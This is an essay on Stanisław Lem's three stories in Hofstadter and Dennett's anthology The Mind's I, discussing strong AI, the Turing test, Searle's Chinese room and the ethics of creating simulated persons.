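# Stanisław Lem's Stories in Hofstadter and Dennett's The Mind's I (1981)

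## The anthology and the three Lem stories in it

The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett edited *The Mind's I: Fantasies and Reflections on Self and Soul*, an anthology about minds and selves that Basic Books published in 1981. It mixes philosophical papers, popular science and fiction, and the editors follow nearly every piece with a commentary headed "Reflections". The three selections by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem all concern people who exist only in an artificial world. Two of them, "The Seventh Sally" and "Non Serviam", raise the questions of whether such people are fully people and what their maker owes them.

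### The editors, the author and a year in Palo Alto

Hofstadter had trained as a physicist and joined the computer science department at Indiana University in 1977, where he began building computer models of mental processes. He had won a Pulitzer Prize for his first book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a long and playful study of how meaning and selfhood could arise from formal rules. Dennett taught philosophy at Tufts University. He had defended a materialist account of the mind in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) and *Brainstorms* (1978), and in the second book he explored the idea that one mind might consist of many simpler agents working together, figurative little people in the brain.

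Lem turned sixty in 1981. He had studied medicine in Lwów and Kraków and started publishing fiction after the war. His first two science fiction novels became required reading in Polish schools. In *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, Jarzębski (1977) calls this somewhat paradoxical, given the novels' technical weaknesses. Lem's reputation abroad rested on *Solaris* (1961), a novel about scientists who fail to understand a living ocean. He also wrote philosophy, including *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a treatise on far-future technologies that discusses artificial worlds at length, so he had already explored the subject of the anthology's stories in nonfiction.

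The book began while Dennett was spending the academic year 1979–80 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in Palo Alto, California. He was in a group of six that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had brought together to work on problems shared by AI and philosophy. Dennett recalls in his memoir *I've Been Thinking* (2023) that Hofstadter, who had just reviewed Dennett's *Brainstorms* very favourably, came to the center, walked him to the Stanford bookstore and signed a copy of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for him. Dennett had never heard of Hofstadter before the review and half expected him to be a leftover flower child. He did not want to do an anthology, but Hofstadter persisted, and they soon had a contract.

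Hofstadter and Dennett both proposed favourite short pieces, Hofstadter more of them. He introduced Dennett to Lem's writing and, "much more important" in Dennett's view, to that of the biologist Richard Dawkins. So at least one philosopher of mind, Dennett himself, came to Lem through the book, while he was co-editing it.

John Searle's place in the volume goes back to the same year. Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, drove down about half a dozen times to talk with the Palo Alto group. According to Dennett, he dropped the agreed topic within minutes each time and turned to the Chinese room, his still unpublished thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Nobody in the group thought the argument was sound, and they grew so tired of it that they stopped the meetings. The editors still reprinted it, a few chapters after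 the last Lem story.

### Twenty-seven selections, with the commentary last

The selections fall into six parts: "A Sense of Self", "Soul Searching", "From Hardware to Software", "Mind as Program", "Created Selves and Free Will" and "The Inner Eye". Book Excerptise's *The Mind's I* reproduces the full table of contents, which includes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", two stories by Jorge Luis Borges, a chapter by Dawkins and extracts from science fiction novels. Lem has three pieces, and only the logician Raymond Smullyan and Hofstadter have as many. Only the last selection, Robert Nozick's "Fiction", has no Reflections. Its narrator says that he and the reader are both fictional characters.

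Anthologists usually introduce their pieces, whereas Hofstadter and Dennett put their commentary afterwards. Dennett no longer remembers which of them suggested this, but he remembers that they wanted readers to meet each author's ideas unprepared, rather like the "naïve subjects" of a psychological experiment. This matters for fiction, because readers finish each Lem story before learning which philosophical problem the editors take it to be about.

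The commentary on the opening selection, Borges's "Borges and I", illustrates the editors' method. They add a short story of their own, in which Pete, waiting in a supermarket queue, watches a security monitor and sees a man in an overcoat having his pocket picked. Pete raises his hand to his mouth in surprise, the man on the screen does the same, and Pete realizes that he is the victim. Until then he had been thinking about himself, but not *as* himself. The editors then wonder whether a robot could make that discovery.

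Lem had used much the same joke, which probably helps explain why Hofstadter thought he belonged in the book. At the start of *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, the inventor Trurl hears distant reports of two constructors without equal and runs in alarm to his friend Klapaucius. Klapaucius explains that the two are themselves, and that their fame has gone round the universe and come back.

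In their *Preface*, Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) decline to answer the big questions directly. They want to jolt both hard-nosed scientific readers and religious ones, and they describe the book as designed "to provoke, disturb and befuddle its readers". The philosopher W. V. Quine replied "A surfeit of whimsy" when Dennett sent him the book in the hope of a blurb.

### Mind as program, the Turing test and simulation

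The introduction is less neutral than the preface. In it, the editors describe an emerging view of the mind as software, "an abstract sort of thing" whose identity does not depend on any particular physical embodiment. A program is a set of instructions that determines what a machine does next, given its current state and input. Machines built very differently can run the same program, because the pattern of steps makes it the same program, whatever the parts are made of. On this view, a belief or a fear is what it is because of its role in such a pattern. The view also implies that human minds happen to run on brains, and that another mind, or even the same one, could in principle run on something else.

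The editors ask whether mentality is like milk or like a song, and favour the song. Anyone who wants milk needs that particular substance, but a song is the same song whether a soprano sings it or a music box plays it. Dennett had made a similar comparison in 1969, when he argued that minds exist in the way voices do. A voice is neither ghostly nor simply a lump of matter in the throat.

Searle, who opposes the theory, gives the clearest short statement of it in his review of the book in *The New York Review of Books*. He divides it into three propositions. The first is that minds are programs, so any system with the right program and the right inputs and outputs literally has a mind. The second, which follows from the first, is that the biology of the brain is irrelevant to what a mind is. The third is that a machine that can convince a competent judge that it has mental states really has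 them. Searle calls this view strong AI and thinks it is false. He supports most of this summary by quoting one of the editors, who writes that minds "may come to exist in programmed machines" and that we shall know by talking to them and listening carefully.

The second proposition fits the editors less well. In one selection, from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, the hero has his mind taped every six months in case of accidents. In the Reflections, as Book Excerptise summarises them, Dennett doubts that such tapes will ever be possible, because a brain's programming lies in its hardware as well as its software. His objection is practical and doesn't rule out separating the pattern from the tissue in principle, but it shows that at least one of the editors had thought about what brains are actually like.

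Searle's third proposition refers to the Turing test, which comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", also included in the anthology. Turing wanted to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with a practical test. In it, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to work out which is which. Turing saw no good reason to deny that a machine thinks if the interrogator cannot reliably tell it from the person.

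*Further Reading* (1981), the editors' annotated bibliography at the back of the book, discusses two programs that were said to have passed versions of the Turing test. Many people took ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychotherapist, for a dramatic real-life case of a computer "passing", an idea that appalled Weizenbaum. The other program, Kenneth Colby's PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient. It "passed" a first experiment in which Colby showed experts transcripts of its conversations. Weizenbaum replied that by this reasoning an electric typewriter is a good scientific model of infantile autism, since one can type in a question and it just sits there and hums. Colby and his colleagues then ran a second experiment to answer the criticism. The exchange shows a weakness in loose versions of the test, since almost anything can match a narrow enough range of behaviour. The test is convincing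 only when the judge may ask whatever he likes.

The remaining idea is simulation, a process in a machine that reproduces the structure and behaviour of something else. A program that simulates a hurricane stores numbers for wind, pressure and temperature and repeatedly updates them using rules that represent the physics. The numbers change as they would in a real hurricane, but the program produces no wind or rain. Searle bases much of his argument on this difference. He says that no one supposes a simulated five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood, and he is amazed at how many people suppose that a simulated mind would be a real one.

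Some things are still real when a machine reproduces them, so the comparison with fire does not settle whether a simulated mind is a mind. A computer that reproduces the steps of a long multiplication has multiplied the numbers. The two sides disagree about whether minds are more like fires or more like multiplications. Those who think the mind is a program say that thinking is nothing more than the pattern. Searle answers that brains produce thoughts through specific causal powers, much as other organs produce milk or bile, and that a formal pattern alone has no such powers. Lem's stories bear directly on this disagreement, because they show the reader simulated people up close, going about their lives, before anyone defines any terms.

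### Where the Lem texts come from

Two of the three stories come from *The Cyberiad*, a cycle of comic fables about robots in a mock-medieval universe of kings, dragons and wandering inventors. Wydawnictwo Literackie in Kraków published the Polish collection, *Cyberiada*, in 1965. Seabury Press published Michael Kandel's English translation in 1974, and Avon published a paperback in 1976. "The Seventh Sally", in which Trurl builds a miniature kingdom for a deposed tyrant to rule, is a complete story, while "The Princess Ineffabelle" is an episode from the longer "Tale of the Three Storytelling Machines of King Genius".

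"Non Serviam" comes from *A Perfect Vacuum* (Polish 1971, English 1979), a collection of reviews of books that do not exist. The imaginary book under review describes the science of breeding conscious beings inside a computer. Kandel translated this piece too, so readers of *The Mind's I* get all three in the same translator's English, although Lem parodies fairy tales in the other two and academic prose in this one.

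| Piece | Place in *The Mind's I* | Reflections | Polish source | English source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Princess Ineffabelle" | Part II, ch. 6, pp. 96–99 | 1 page | *Cyberiada*, 1965 | *The Cyberiad*, 1974 |
| "The Seventh Sally" | Part V, ch. 18, pp. 287–295 | 2 pages | *Cyberiada*, 1965 | *The Cyberiad*, 1974 |
| "Non Serviam" | Part V, ch. 19, pp. 296–320 | 4 pages | *A Perfect Vacuum*, 1971 | *A Perfect Vacuum*, 1979 |

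The second and third Lem stories open Part V, "Created Selves and Free Will". Smullyan's dialogue between a mortal and God follows them, and then Borges's "The Circular Ruins", about a man who dreams another man into existence. The next chapter, 22, is Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs", which contains the Chinese room. The editors' Reflections on Searle take up ten pages, more than their Reflections on the three Lem stories combined.

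Searle complained in his review of "at least a hint of the disingenuous" in the book, which its editors present as a set of diverse musings but weight towards one side. The order of Part V gives his complaint some support. Before readers reach the Chinese room, they have read some thirty pages of Lem about simulated people with troubles and opinions of their own, and it takes effort to go back to thinking of them as symbols on slips of paper. But the editors printed Searle's paper in full, and a reader who finds it convincing can reread Lem more sceptically.

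### "The Princess Ineffabelle"

The editors had little to add to the shortest of the three stories. In it, King Zipperupus falls in love with Princess Ineffabelle in a dream and wants to meet her. A wizard can show her to him, but only as part of a digital simulation. To be with her, the king would have to enter the simulation and leave his own world for good. He is about to do so when he gets out of the dream, to the disappointment of his Lord High Thaumaturge, a scheming courtier.

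This short story raises two problems. The first is whether there is anyone there for the king to love when he loves the princess. The second is whether the king, if the wizard turned him into a pattern in the machine, would find himself beside her or would cease to exist while something with his memories courted her. Someone who believes the mind is a program can answer the first by saying that if the simulation is good enough, she is as real as he is. The second is harder even for such a believer, because a pattern can exist in two places at once and a king presumably cannot. Dennett and others take up that puzzle later in the book, in stories about copied and transplanted minds. Lem also sets the whole offer inside a dream, so Zipperupus is already in an unreal world when he considers entering another.

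In the single page of Reflections, Hofstadter praises the wit of Kandel's translation. A page leaves little room for argument, and much of the argument comes from the neighbouring selections. Turing's paper and a dialogue by Hofstadter about the Turing test come just before the story, and two extracts from a novel by Terrel Miedaner come just after it. In the second extract, a scientist hands a woman a hammer and invites her to "kill" a little machine that runs about the room looking for electric sockets. She damages it, it begins to whimper like a baby, and she cannot finish the job.

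Turing's interrogator tries to expose the machine, but the king and the woman in the neighboring chapters are not running a Turing test. Zipperupus is in love and has good reason not to look too closely, and the woman relents at a sound that an engineer could have added to make her relent. Their reactions are good evidence that people readily treat machines as conscious, but very weak evidence that the machines are conscious.

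## Whether a perfectly simulated sufferer suffers: "The Seventh Sally"

Trurl, a vain inventor famous for his good deeds, is flying through space when he finds a king, Excelsius, stranded on an asteroid. Excelsius has lost his throne to a revolt and demands it back. Trurl sees the king's iron fingers clutch the air and guesses that he would treat the rebels cruelly, so he refuses. But he feels sorry for the king and builds him a new kingdom that fits into a box.

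Lem lists the contents of the box with relish: towns, rivers, armies, conspirators, a handful of traitors, one messiah and one great poet. Trurl makes the officials arrogant and servile and the children very noisy. He then shows Excelsius how to start wars, put down rebellions and collect taxes with a set of carved knobs. As a trial, the king declares martial law and a special levy. A year later by the box's calendar, he abolishes one death penalty and lightens the levy, and a cry of gratitude comes up through the glass like the squeaking of mice lifted by their tails. Trurl goes home pleased that he has satisfied a tyrant and that the tyrant's old subjects are safe.

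His friend and fellow inventor Klapaucius tells him that he has committed a terrible crime.

### Trurl's defence

Trurl first says that the kingdom is only a model, three feet by two by two and a half. When Klapaucius asks what it is a model of, Trurl says that it models a civilization, a hundred million times smaller. Klapaucius then asks whether the two of them would become a model if a civilization a hundred million times larger than their own existed somewhere. For the people in the box, the journey from the capital to a corner takes months. Trurl has no answer and drops the point. Size does influence people's sympathies, though. Hofstadter and Dennett remark in their introduction that if houseflies were as big as we are, we would be much more confident that it hurts them to lose their wings.

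Trurl next argues that the events in the box are not genuine, because they happen only as he programmed them. Klapaucius asks whether he means that the box is empty and the beheadings are an illusion. Trurl has to admit that they are real, but says they are only microscopic events that he produced by manipulating atoms. He thereby concedes that something happens in the box when the king orders a flogging, which leaves only the question of what kind of event it is. That Trurl planned these events does little to support his argument, since a child whose parents planned its birth feels pain like any other.

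Trurl falls back on physics, arguing that the births, loves and denunciations are nothing but electrons moving in space. Klapaucius first gets him to agree that the processes are self-organizing, meaning that they sustain themselves and form patterns without anyone steering each event. He then points out that the same description fits Trurl. When Trurl daydreams, circuits in his head connect and disconnect, and he experiences the result as fear or longing. Trurl therefore can't use the electron argument to deny feeling in the box without also denying his own.

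This reply is stronger inside the story than outside it, because Trurl, Klapaucius and King Excelsius are all robots. Readers who think that no machine can feel must also conclude that the king's rage and Trurl's vanity are unfelt, and that no one in the story can suffer. But human readers can accept everything Klapaucius says about robots and still suspect that a biological brain does something that circuits do not.

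### The dolls and the missing proof

Klapaucius then imagines a series of torturers with more and more lifelike victims. The first beats a crude idol of wood or wax, a poor mockery of torture. The next has a doll with a recording in its belly, so that it groans when he hits it. Then comes a doll that begs for mercy, which Klapaucius calls a homeostat, a device that reacts to disturbances to keep its own condition steady. Later dolls weep, bleed and fear death. He concludes that when the imitator is perfect, "the semblance becomes the truth, the pretense a reality".

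The series is persuasive, but Klapaucius treats fear of death as just one more improvement, like tears and blood. An engineer can add tears and blood to a doll, and an onlooker can check that they are there. Fear of death is a state of mind, so a doll that really has it is already conscious, and Trurl's whole case is that visible improvements never add up to such a state. The homeostat supports the argument better, because it differs from the doll with the recording in how it works as well as in how it sounds. A recording groans in the same way whatever happens, while a homeostat registers damage and acts to limit it, which is at least part of what pain does in an animal.

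Trurl objects that electrons also move around in phonographs, and nobody pities a phonograph. He says his subjects sob and die when beheaded because he set the parameters that way, and that examining the electrons in their heads will never reveal whether they feel it. Klapaucius answers that a phonograph won't run errands or fall on its knees. He adds that nobody can hand over his suffering to be weighed and bitten like a coin. "A sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer", he says, and he challenges Trurl to prove that the subjects feel nothing.

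Trurl quietly admits that he can't prove it. He had thought about such a proof while the box was still empty, and he designed the kingdom so that nobody could find one. Excelsius was a tyrant and wanted subjects who really minded how he treated them. If he had suspected that they were puppets, governing them would have become a mechanical game and lost its dignity.

### Five hours outside, three hundred years inside

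Klapaucius adds that whole centuries have passed in the box while he and Trurl have been talking. His arithmetic is sound, since a year inside takes "hardly a minute" outside, which means the kingdom runs at least half a million times faster than the asteroid it sits on. If Trurl got home five hours ago, about 300 years have passed inside, and some ten generations have been born under Excelsius. A subject who lives to seventy dies about seventy minutes after birth by outside time. When the king tried out martial law to see how the knobs worked, his subjects lived under it for a year.

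The difference in speed also affects what anyone outside can observe. About six days pass in the box for every second outside, so an execution is over too quickly for the king to see. He can watch crowds and hear a general squeak, but he can't question an individual subject, who would wait about a month for him to finish a five-second sentence. Excelsius therefore has much poorer evidence about his subjects' feelings than the judge in a Turing test has about a machine. Neither he nor Trurl is well placed to notice a person, because Excelsius deals with his subjects as statistics and Trurl built them one parameter at a time.

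Trurl rushes back to his ship with Klapaucius, and on the way they discuss what to do. Trurl wants to take the kingdom from the king and is about to shout that he will destroy it, but he chokes on the first syllable. His hesitation is revealing, since he would have no reason to hesitate over smashing a toy. He then proposes an election. Klapaucius reminds him that he programmed everyone to be a feudal lord or a shiftless vassal, so a vote would change nothing unless he first took the whole society apart and rebuilt it. Trurl asks where changing structures ends and tampering with minds begins, and Klapaucius has no answer, though he has had one for everything until then.

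By the time Trurl and Klapaucius arrive, the subjects have solved the problem themselves. They have broken out of the box and covered the asteroid with cities, and microscopic boats are sailing on the puddles. A mushroom cloud the size of a thimble shows that they have discovered atomic energy. Europe took about seven hundred years to get from citadels and swordplay to the atom bomb, and in the box that much time passes in less than twelve hours. Excelsius, who had thought himself far too big for his subjects to threaten, is now their moon, and the remains of the glass lid have become a temple.

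Trurl mutters that it was only a model. Klapaucius tells him that by refusing to build mere clockwork, he made the opposite of a mechanism. Lem's Polish title, which means roughly that Trurl's own perfection led him to evil, states the moral more bluntly than Kandel's English one. The ending makes Trurl look foolish, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because the subjects' escape shows only that they could plan, cooperate and exceed their maker's intentions. A sufficiently clever system might do all that without feeling anything.

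### What Klapaucius proves

Klapaucius wins the argument only in that Trurl runs out of replies. He shows that none of Trurl's reasons for denying that the subjects feel is any good, since Trurl's own case shows that small size, artificial origin and electrons are all compatible with feeling. But he doesn't show that the subjects do feel, and he couldn't prove it. He demands a proof that they don't, but Trurl designed the box to rule out such a proof, so the lack of one isn't evidence either way.

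His remark about sufferers would close the gap, but it may mean either that we judge suffering by behaviour because we have no other evidence, or that suffering is simply behaving in a certain way. Taken strictly, the second claim seems false, since an actor can behave like a sufferer for a whole evening without being in pain, and a paralysed patient can be in agony without moving. The first is much more plausible, but evidence can mislead, most easily when somebody has arranged it. A stranger's groan is good evidence of pain partly because the stranger has a body like ours and nobody built him to sound convincing, whereas Trurl did build his subjects to be convincing.

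Defenders of Klapaucius can strengthen his position by appealing to inner organization as well as behaviour. *Further Reading* recommends a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, "Psychologism and Behaviorism", which contains the standard counterexample to judging by behaviour alone. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would talk as well as a person but understand nothing. This machine doesn't refute Klapaucius, because he asked whether the processes in the box organize themselves before he said anything about behaviour, and a giant table of stored answers does not organize itself. His best argument is therefore that the subjects behave like sufferers and that their behaviour comes from inner processes arranged like those of known sufferers. That is close to the view of the mind as a program, and it is much harder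 to refute than his slogan.

The Reflections on the story take up only pages 294 and 295, but the book's introduction discusses the underlying problem. Hofstadter and Dennett distinguish between consciousness as we know it from the inside, where it seems to be either on or off, and the outward signs by which we attribute it to others. Nobody can check that the two go together in anyone else, because what other people say about their inner lives is one more outward sign. If a cleverly designed robot showed all the right signs, it seems we could never tell whether it was conscious.

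The editors suspect that something has gone wrong if the question looks unanswerable. They point out that they have been writing "we" and "our" for several paragraphs and the reader has not objected, so nobody seriously doubts that other human beings are conscious. They say it is tempting to conclude that observation must be able to answer any serious question about the robot. But our confidence about other people may rest on their being built like us, and the robot is not built like us.

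### Searle and the thirsty beer cans

If anyone could give Trurl the proof he lacks, it would be John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle accepts weak AI, which treats the computer only as a powerful tool for studying the mind, but attacks strong AI.

Searle's attack in The New York Review of Books in April 1982 starts with thirst. Secretions from the kidneys lead to the production of angiotensin, which travels to the hypothalamus and sets off a series of neuron firings. As far as anyone knows, those firings are a large part of what causes thirst. A computer can simulate the whole sequence and even print "Boy, am I thirsty!" at the end. But Searle sees no more reason to think this makes the computer thirsty than to expect a simulated fire to burn anything down.

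If only the program matters, it can run on anything stable and complex enough, so Searle then imagines a computer made of millions of old beer cans, with levers, powered by windmills. Whenever a neuron would fire, one can bangs into another, and at the end a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Searle stresses that his opponents cannot say merely that the cans might be thirsty, because if having a mind is just running the right program, the cans *must* be thirsty.

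An absurd-looking example is weak evidence by itself, since neurons don't look thirsty either, so Searle's main argument is about what programs are. A program manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and nothing in it specifies what the symbols mean. A pocket calculator prints 9 when someone enters 3 × 3, but it doesn't understand that "9" means nine. In Searle's terms, it has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

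Searle illustrates this with the Chinese room. He imagines that he, knowing no Chinese, is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching them by shape. People outside pass in symbols they call questions, and he passes back symbols they call answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. He adds that he could work through the thirst program in the same way without getting thirsty. Presumably he could also work through a program for being flogged without feeling pain.

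Searle denies that he is prejudiced against silicon, though people often take him to be. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he rejects the view that a computer could not be conscious because it was made of transistors. He thinks a material other than brain tissue might have the causal powers he attributes to brains.

### The systems reply and the slips of paper

Hofstadter and Dennett accept that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they say that the whole system understands it. That system includes the man, the rule book, the symbols and their interactions. The man is roughly like a single component in a computer, and nobody expects a component to understand what the machine is doing.

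In his review, Searle answers by supposing that the man memorizes the rule book, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so neither does the system. Searle also complains that the editors fabricated a quotation. They say he "casually" describes the rest of the system as "a few slips of paper", a phrase he never wrote, and they repeat it and build on it. He infers from the initials at the end of the Reflections that Hofstadter was responsible.

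Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that June. He admitted that he and Hofstadter had misquoted Searle's phrase "bits of paper" five times. He apologized, promised a correction in future printings and denied any intention to deceive. He also said that the correction would not require changing another word of their argument. Searle disagreed, because their case depended on the program's size and complexity, and he had made it clear that the program would fill a very large number of bits of paper. Searle was right to be annoyed, but "bits of paper" also makes the system sound small, and Dennett's argument works just as well against that phrase.

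That argument is about levels. Dennett suggests replacing the bits of paper with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds much more like a system with abilities that none of its parts has. Searle had earlier mocked Dennett's claim that he understands English while his brain does not, comparing it to claiming that he digests pizza while his stomach does not. Dennett tells him to try "enjoy" instead of "digest". People enjoy pizza, and it would be silly to look for the part of a person that enjoys it. By the same reasoning, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show whether the system he belongs to understands it, even after he has memorized the rule book.

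Searle replied that he had never denied the difference between levels. He thinks it is irrelevant, because the system has no more way than the man to attach meaning to the symbols, and nobody has explained how it could. This is his strongest point in the exchange, since the systems reply shows only that the system could understand even if the man doesn't.

Dennett's better argument starts from the fact that a running program can really control an oil refinery. He reports that Searle had conceded in conversation that a computer, even one made of beer cans and suitably speeded up, could in principle take over all of the brain's control of a human body. The body would then walk, talk and complain exactly as before. If it lacked a mind, the missing brain must have had some further power that made no difference to anything the body did. Dennett asks where the physical effects of such a power would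 show up, and says he doesn't believe in it.

Searle answers that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles. The comparison does show that equal performance doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. But an engineer can check a locomotive for a boiler, while Searle can say only which processes accompany thirst in human beings, not which features of those processes something made of tin would need in order to be thirsty. He and Dennett never settled the matter. In a later letter Dennett counted seven criticisms of the Chinese room that he had published between 1980 and 1993, and complained that Searle kept presenting the same thought experiment without answering them.

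### Whether the objection reaches the box

In his review, Searle counts the three Lem pieces among the book's science fiction but does not discuss them, and the June exchange doesn't mention them. His objection clearly bears on "The Seventh Sally", but how far it succeeds depends on what Trurl built, which Lem describes in two ways.

Trurl sometimes makes the kingdom sound like software, as when he talks of parameters, feedback and a "simulator of statehood". If the subjects are only a program, Searle's argument applies in full, and Klapaucius is wrong to think that a good enough imitation of suffering must become real suffering. Even so, Searle would not have proved that the box is free of pain. He says nobody can rule out in advance that the electrical properties of an ordinary computer happen to reproduce some of the brain's causal powers.

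But Trurl also says that he made the subjects by manipulating atoms, and at the end they climb out and build bridges. Simulated people can't do that, any more than a simulated fire can burn down a neighbourhood. Beings who sail real puddles and set off real bombs, however small, are more like tiny robots than characters in a computer, so the comparison doesn't apply to them. Searle would then have to ask whether whatever they have in their heads does what a brain does, and he has no test for that. Without one, he couldn't tell Trurl that they don't suffer, though he could still tell Klapaucius that their behaviour doesn't prove they do.

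## What a maker owes to created minds: "Non Serviam"

Klapaucius accuses Trurl of a crime that neither can prove, because neither can show that the people in the box feel anything. In "Non Serviam", everyone agrees that the beings inside the computer think and have emotions, and the argument is about what they and their maker owe each other. The title is Latin for "I will not serve", words that Christian tradition attributes to Lucifer.

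The piece is one of Lem's reviews of imaginary books, here a scholarly work, also called *Non Serviam*, by Professor James Dobb. Dobb practises personetics, an imaginary science of making persons, or personoids, who exist only inside a computed world. Lem puts three speakers between himself and the reader (Lem, 1983, printed in the Dutch magazine *De Revisor. Jaargang 10*). The personoids argue about God, Dobb eavesdrops on them, and an unnamed reviewer summarises Dobb. So when a personoid concludes that nobody owes God anything, the reader can't simply take this for Lem's opinion. Lem called himself an agnostic, and the conclusion would suit an agnostic. But the personoid who reaches it doesn't know, as every reader does, that this world has a maker who is listening.

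The book-review form also lets Lem leave some things unexplained. When the technicalities get hard, the reviewer excuses himself by saying that Dobb doesn't go into them either. According to an essay published with the translation in De Revisor, Lem has consciousness arise when someone builds contradictions into a personoid's logic, but he never explains how to do it. That omission is acceptable in fiction, though it means the story is no evidence that such minds are possible.

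### Personetics, step by step

The experimenter first chooses axioms, which fix the world's number of dimensions, among other things. He then runs the computer at top speed, so that ages pass inside during a few minutes outside. Preparing a world takes a couple of hours, according to the English translation as quoted in the blog post *Personetics* (2005). The world has dimensions but no physical space. Lem's reviewer explains this with a cube and a tesseract, the cube's four-dimensional counterpart. Geometry describes both equally well, but people can build only the cube out of wood. That difference doesn't exist for personoids, because their whole world consists of mathematics. Logic limits them as physics limits us, so they can think of a contradiction but can't bring one about.

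Much of their world lies dormant until their own activity makes the computer generate it, and what they investigate first affects what they find. The reviewer compares them to people who study mechanics before anything else and come to see the universe as a giant clock. That picture is inaccurate, but it lets them build working machines.

Each personoid starts with a core that includes a tiny vocabulary and some rules of grammar. The experimenters would rather let personoids invent their own language, but that would take twelve years even at top speed, and nobody outside would understand it. A solitary personoid never gets beyond rudimentary thinking, because reasoning needs practice in speech. Groups of four to seven are best for developing speech and exploring. Larger social processes need more personoids, and the biggest computers hold about a thousand.

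Personoids have no bodies or senses. To an observer with a probe in the machine, each one looks like a coherent cloud of processes with a rough centre. Two clouds can drift into each other. If they overlap slightly, both personoids have the same memory, which they find as disturbing as a person would find strange voices in his head. If they overlap too far, one may absorb the other. Personeticists call this murder, and personoids learn what evil is from the danger of it.

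The last ingredient is conflict. The reviewer thinks human consciousness is a botched job, because evolution kept adding new controls without removing the old ones. Instinct and deliberation therefore conflict, and consciousness is a makeshift way of settling their disputes that never fully succeeds, so a sensible engineer would leave it out. An ordinary computer has no such conflicts, so it never becomes conscious, even if it converses perfectly and calls itself "I". The reviewer compares it to a billion brilliantly trained parrots and ranks it below the stupidest human being. A personetic program creates these conflicts on purpose, by making a personoid's feelings partly contradict its reason.

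The reviewer believes that the right program is enough for a mind, but that good conversation doesn't show that a machine is running it. This view fits neither side of the debate over the Chinese room. He rejects the Turing test because he thinks a machine could pass it without having a mind. But he can't accept Searle's objection to simulated minds either, because personoids are also programs and run on the same kind of machine. His position is coherent, but its weakness is that he supports his theory of consciousness mostly with metaphors, such as mirrors reflecting mirrors and a cork bobbing on the waves.

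### SHRDLU, the Game of Life and much smaller worlds

In *Further Reading*, Hofstadter and Dennett say that AI textbooks describe simulated worlds rather like Lem's, "except the worlds are much smaller", and add that "hard reality has a way of cramping one's style". The best known of these toy worlds belonged to SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. A user typed instructions in English, such as a request to put a red block on a green one. The program interpreted the sentence, planned the moves and carried them out with a simulated arm. It could also answer questions about what it had done and why. The table, arm and blocks existed only as stored descriptions that the program kept up to date.

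The Reflections on "Non Serviam" quote a comment on SHRDLU by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which *Further Reading* traces to his 1980 paper on "methodological solipsism". Fodor argues that a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, not to whether they are true. SHRDLU would run the same way if its simulated blocks were real. Since they aren't, he concludes that all its beliefs about them are false.

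Dobb would disagree, at least about personoids. His fictional colleague Sainter compares them to people in the philosophy of George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century bishop who held that things exist only in being perceived. The Polish article *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości* also connects the story with the problems Berkeley raised. But Dobb heatedly rejects the comparison. He says that we, as makers of that world, know that what the personoids perceive exists in the computer independently of them, though only in the way mathematical objects exist. By that standard, "the red block is on the green one" is true in SHRDLU's world whenever the right entries in memory stand in the right relation.

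The answer depends on what the words refer to. SHRDLU got the word "block" from Winograd, who meant a solid object, so Fodor has a good case. The personoids' language also began as programmed English. But hundreds of generations have since used it only among themselves, to deal with their own surroundings. It is hard to see what their words could now refer to other than those surroundings, so Dobb is more convincing about them than he would be about SHRDLU.

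The editors also recommend Martin Gardner's 1970 column in *Scientific American* on the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Life is even simpler than a world of blocks. It is a grid of squares, each live or dead, which all change together at each step. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These rules produce patterns that nobody wrote into them, such as the glider, a group of five live squares that re-forms one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

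A glider consists only of squares switching on and off, yet an observer can be right or wrong about where it is. This supports Dobb's claim that there are facts inside a computed world. Patterns in Life can also carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so anyone who thinks minds are programs should accept that a large enough grid could contain a personoid. Searle, who denies that minds are programs, would not accept this, and nothing observed in gliders so far suggests that they can suffer.

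Lem devotes the end of "Non Serviam" to ethics, but the further reading the editors recommend on the story is all about simulated worlds and the programs in them. None of it is about what the maker of such a world owes its inhabitants. This fits Searle's remark in The New York Review of Books that the "main ideological aim" of The Mind's I is to advance the theory that minds are programs.

### The cruelest science

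According to the reviewer, people call personetics the cruelest science. Mathematics gives the personoids endless room, so the reviewer calls it nonsense when journalists pity them as prisoners without space. The cruelty comes from making beings who are bound to ask where they came from and whether anybody intended them to exist. Their makers know the answer, but giving it would mean telling the personoids that their infinite universe is a tiny capsule in somebody else's. Some personeticists reply that the two worlds are on equal terms, since neither needs the other. Lem's Dobb calls this sophistry, because there is no doubt about who created and confined whom.

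Dobb holds himself doubly responsible, for creating the personoids and for confining them within his research. Scientists who cut up live animals used to excuse themselves by saying the animals weren't fully conscious, and Dobb admits he can't use that excuse. He thinks his eavesdropping is unethical and at times shameful, but he continues because he believes science needs such experiments.

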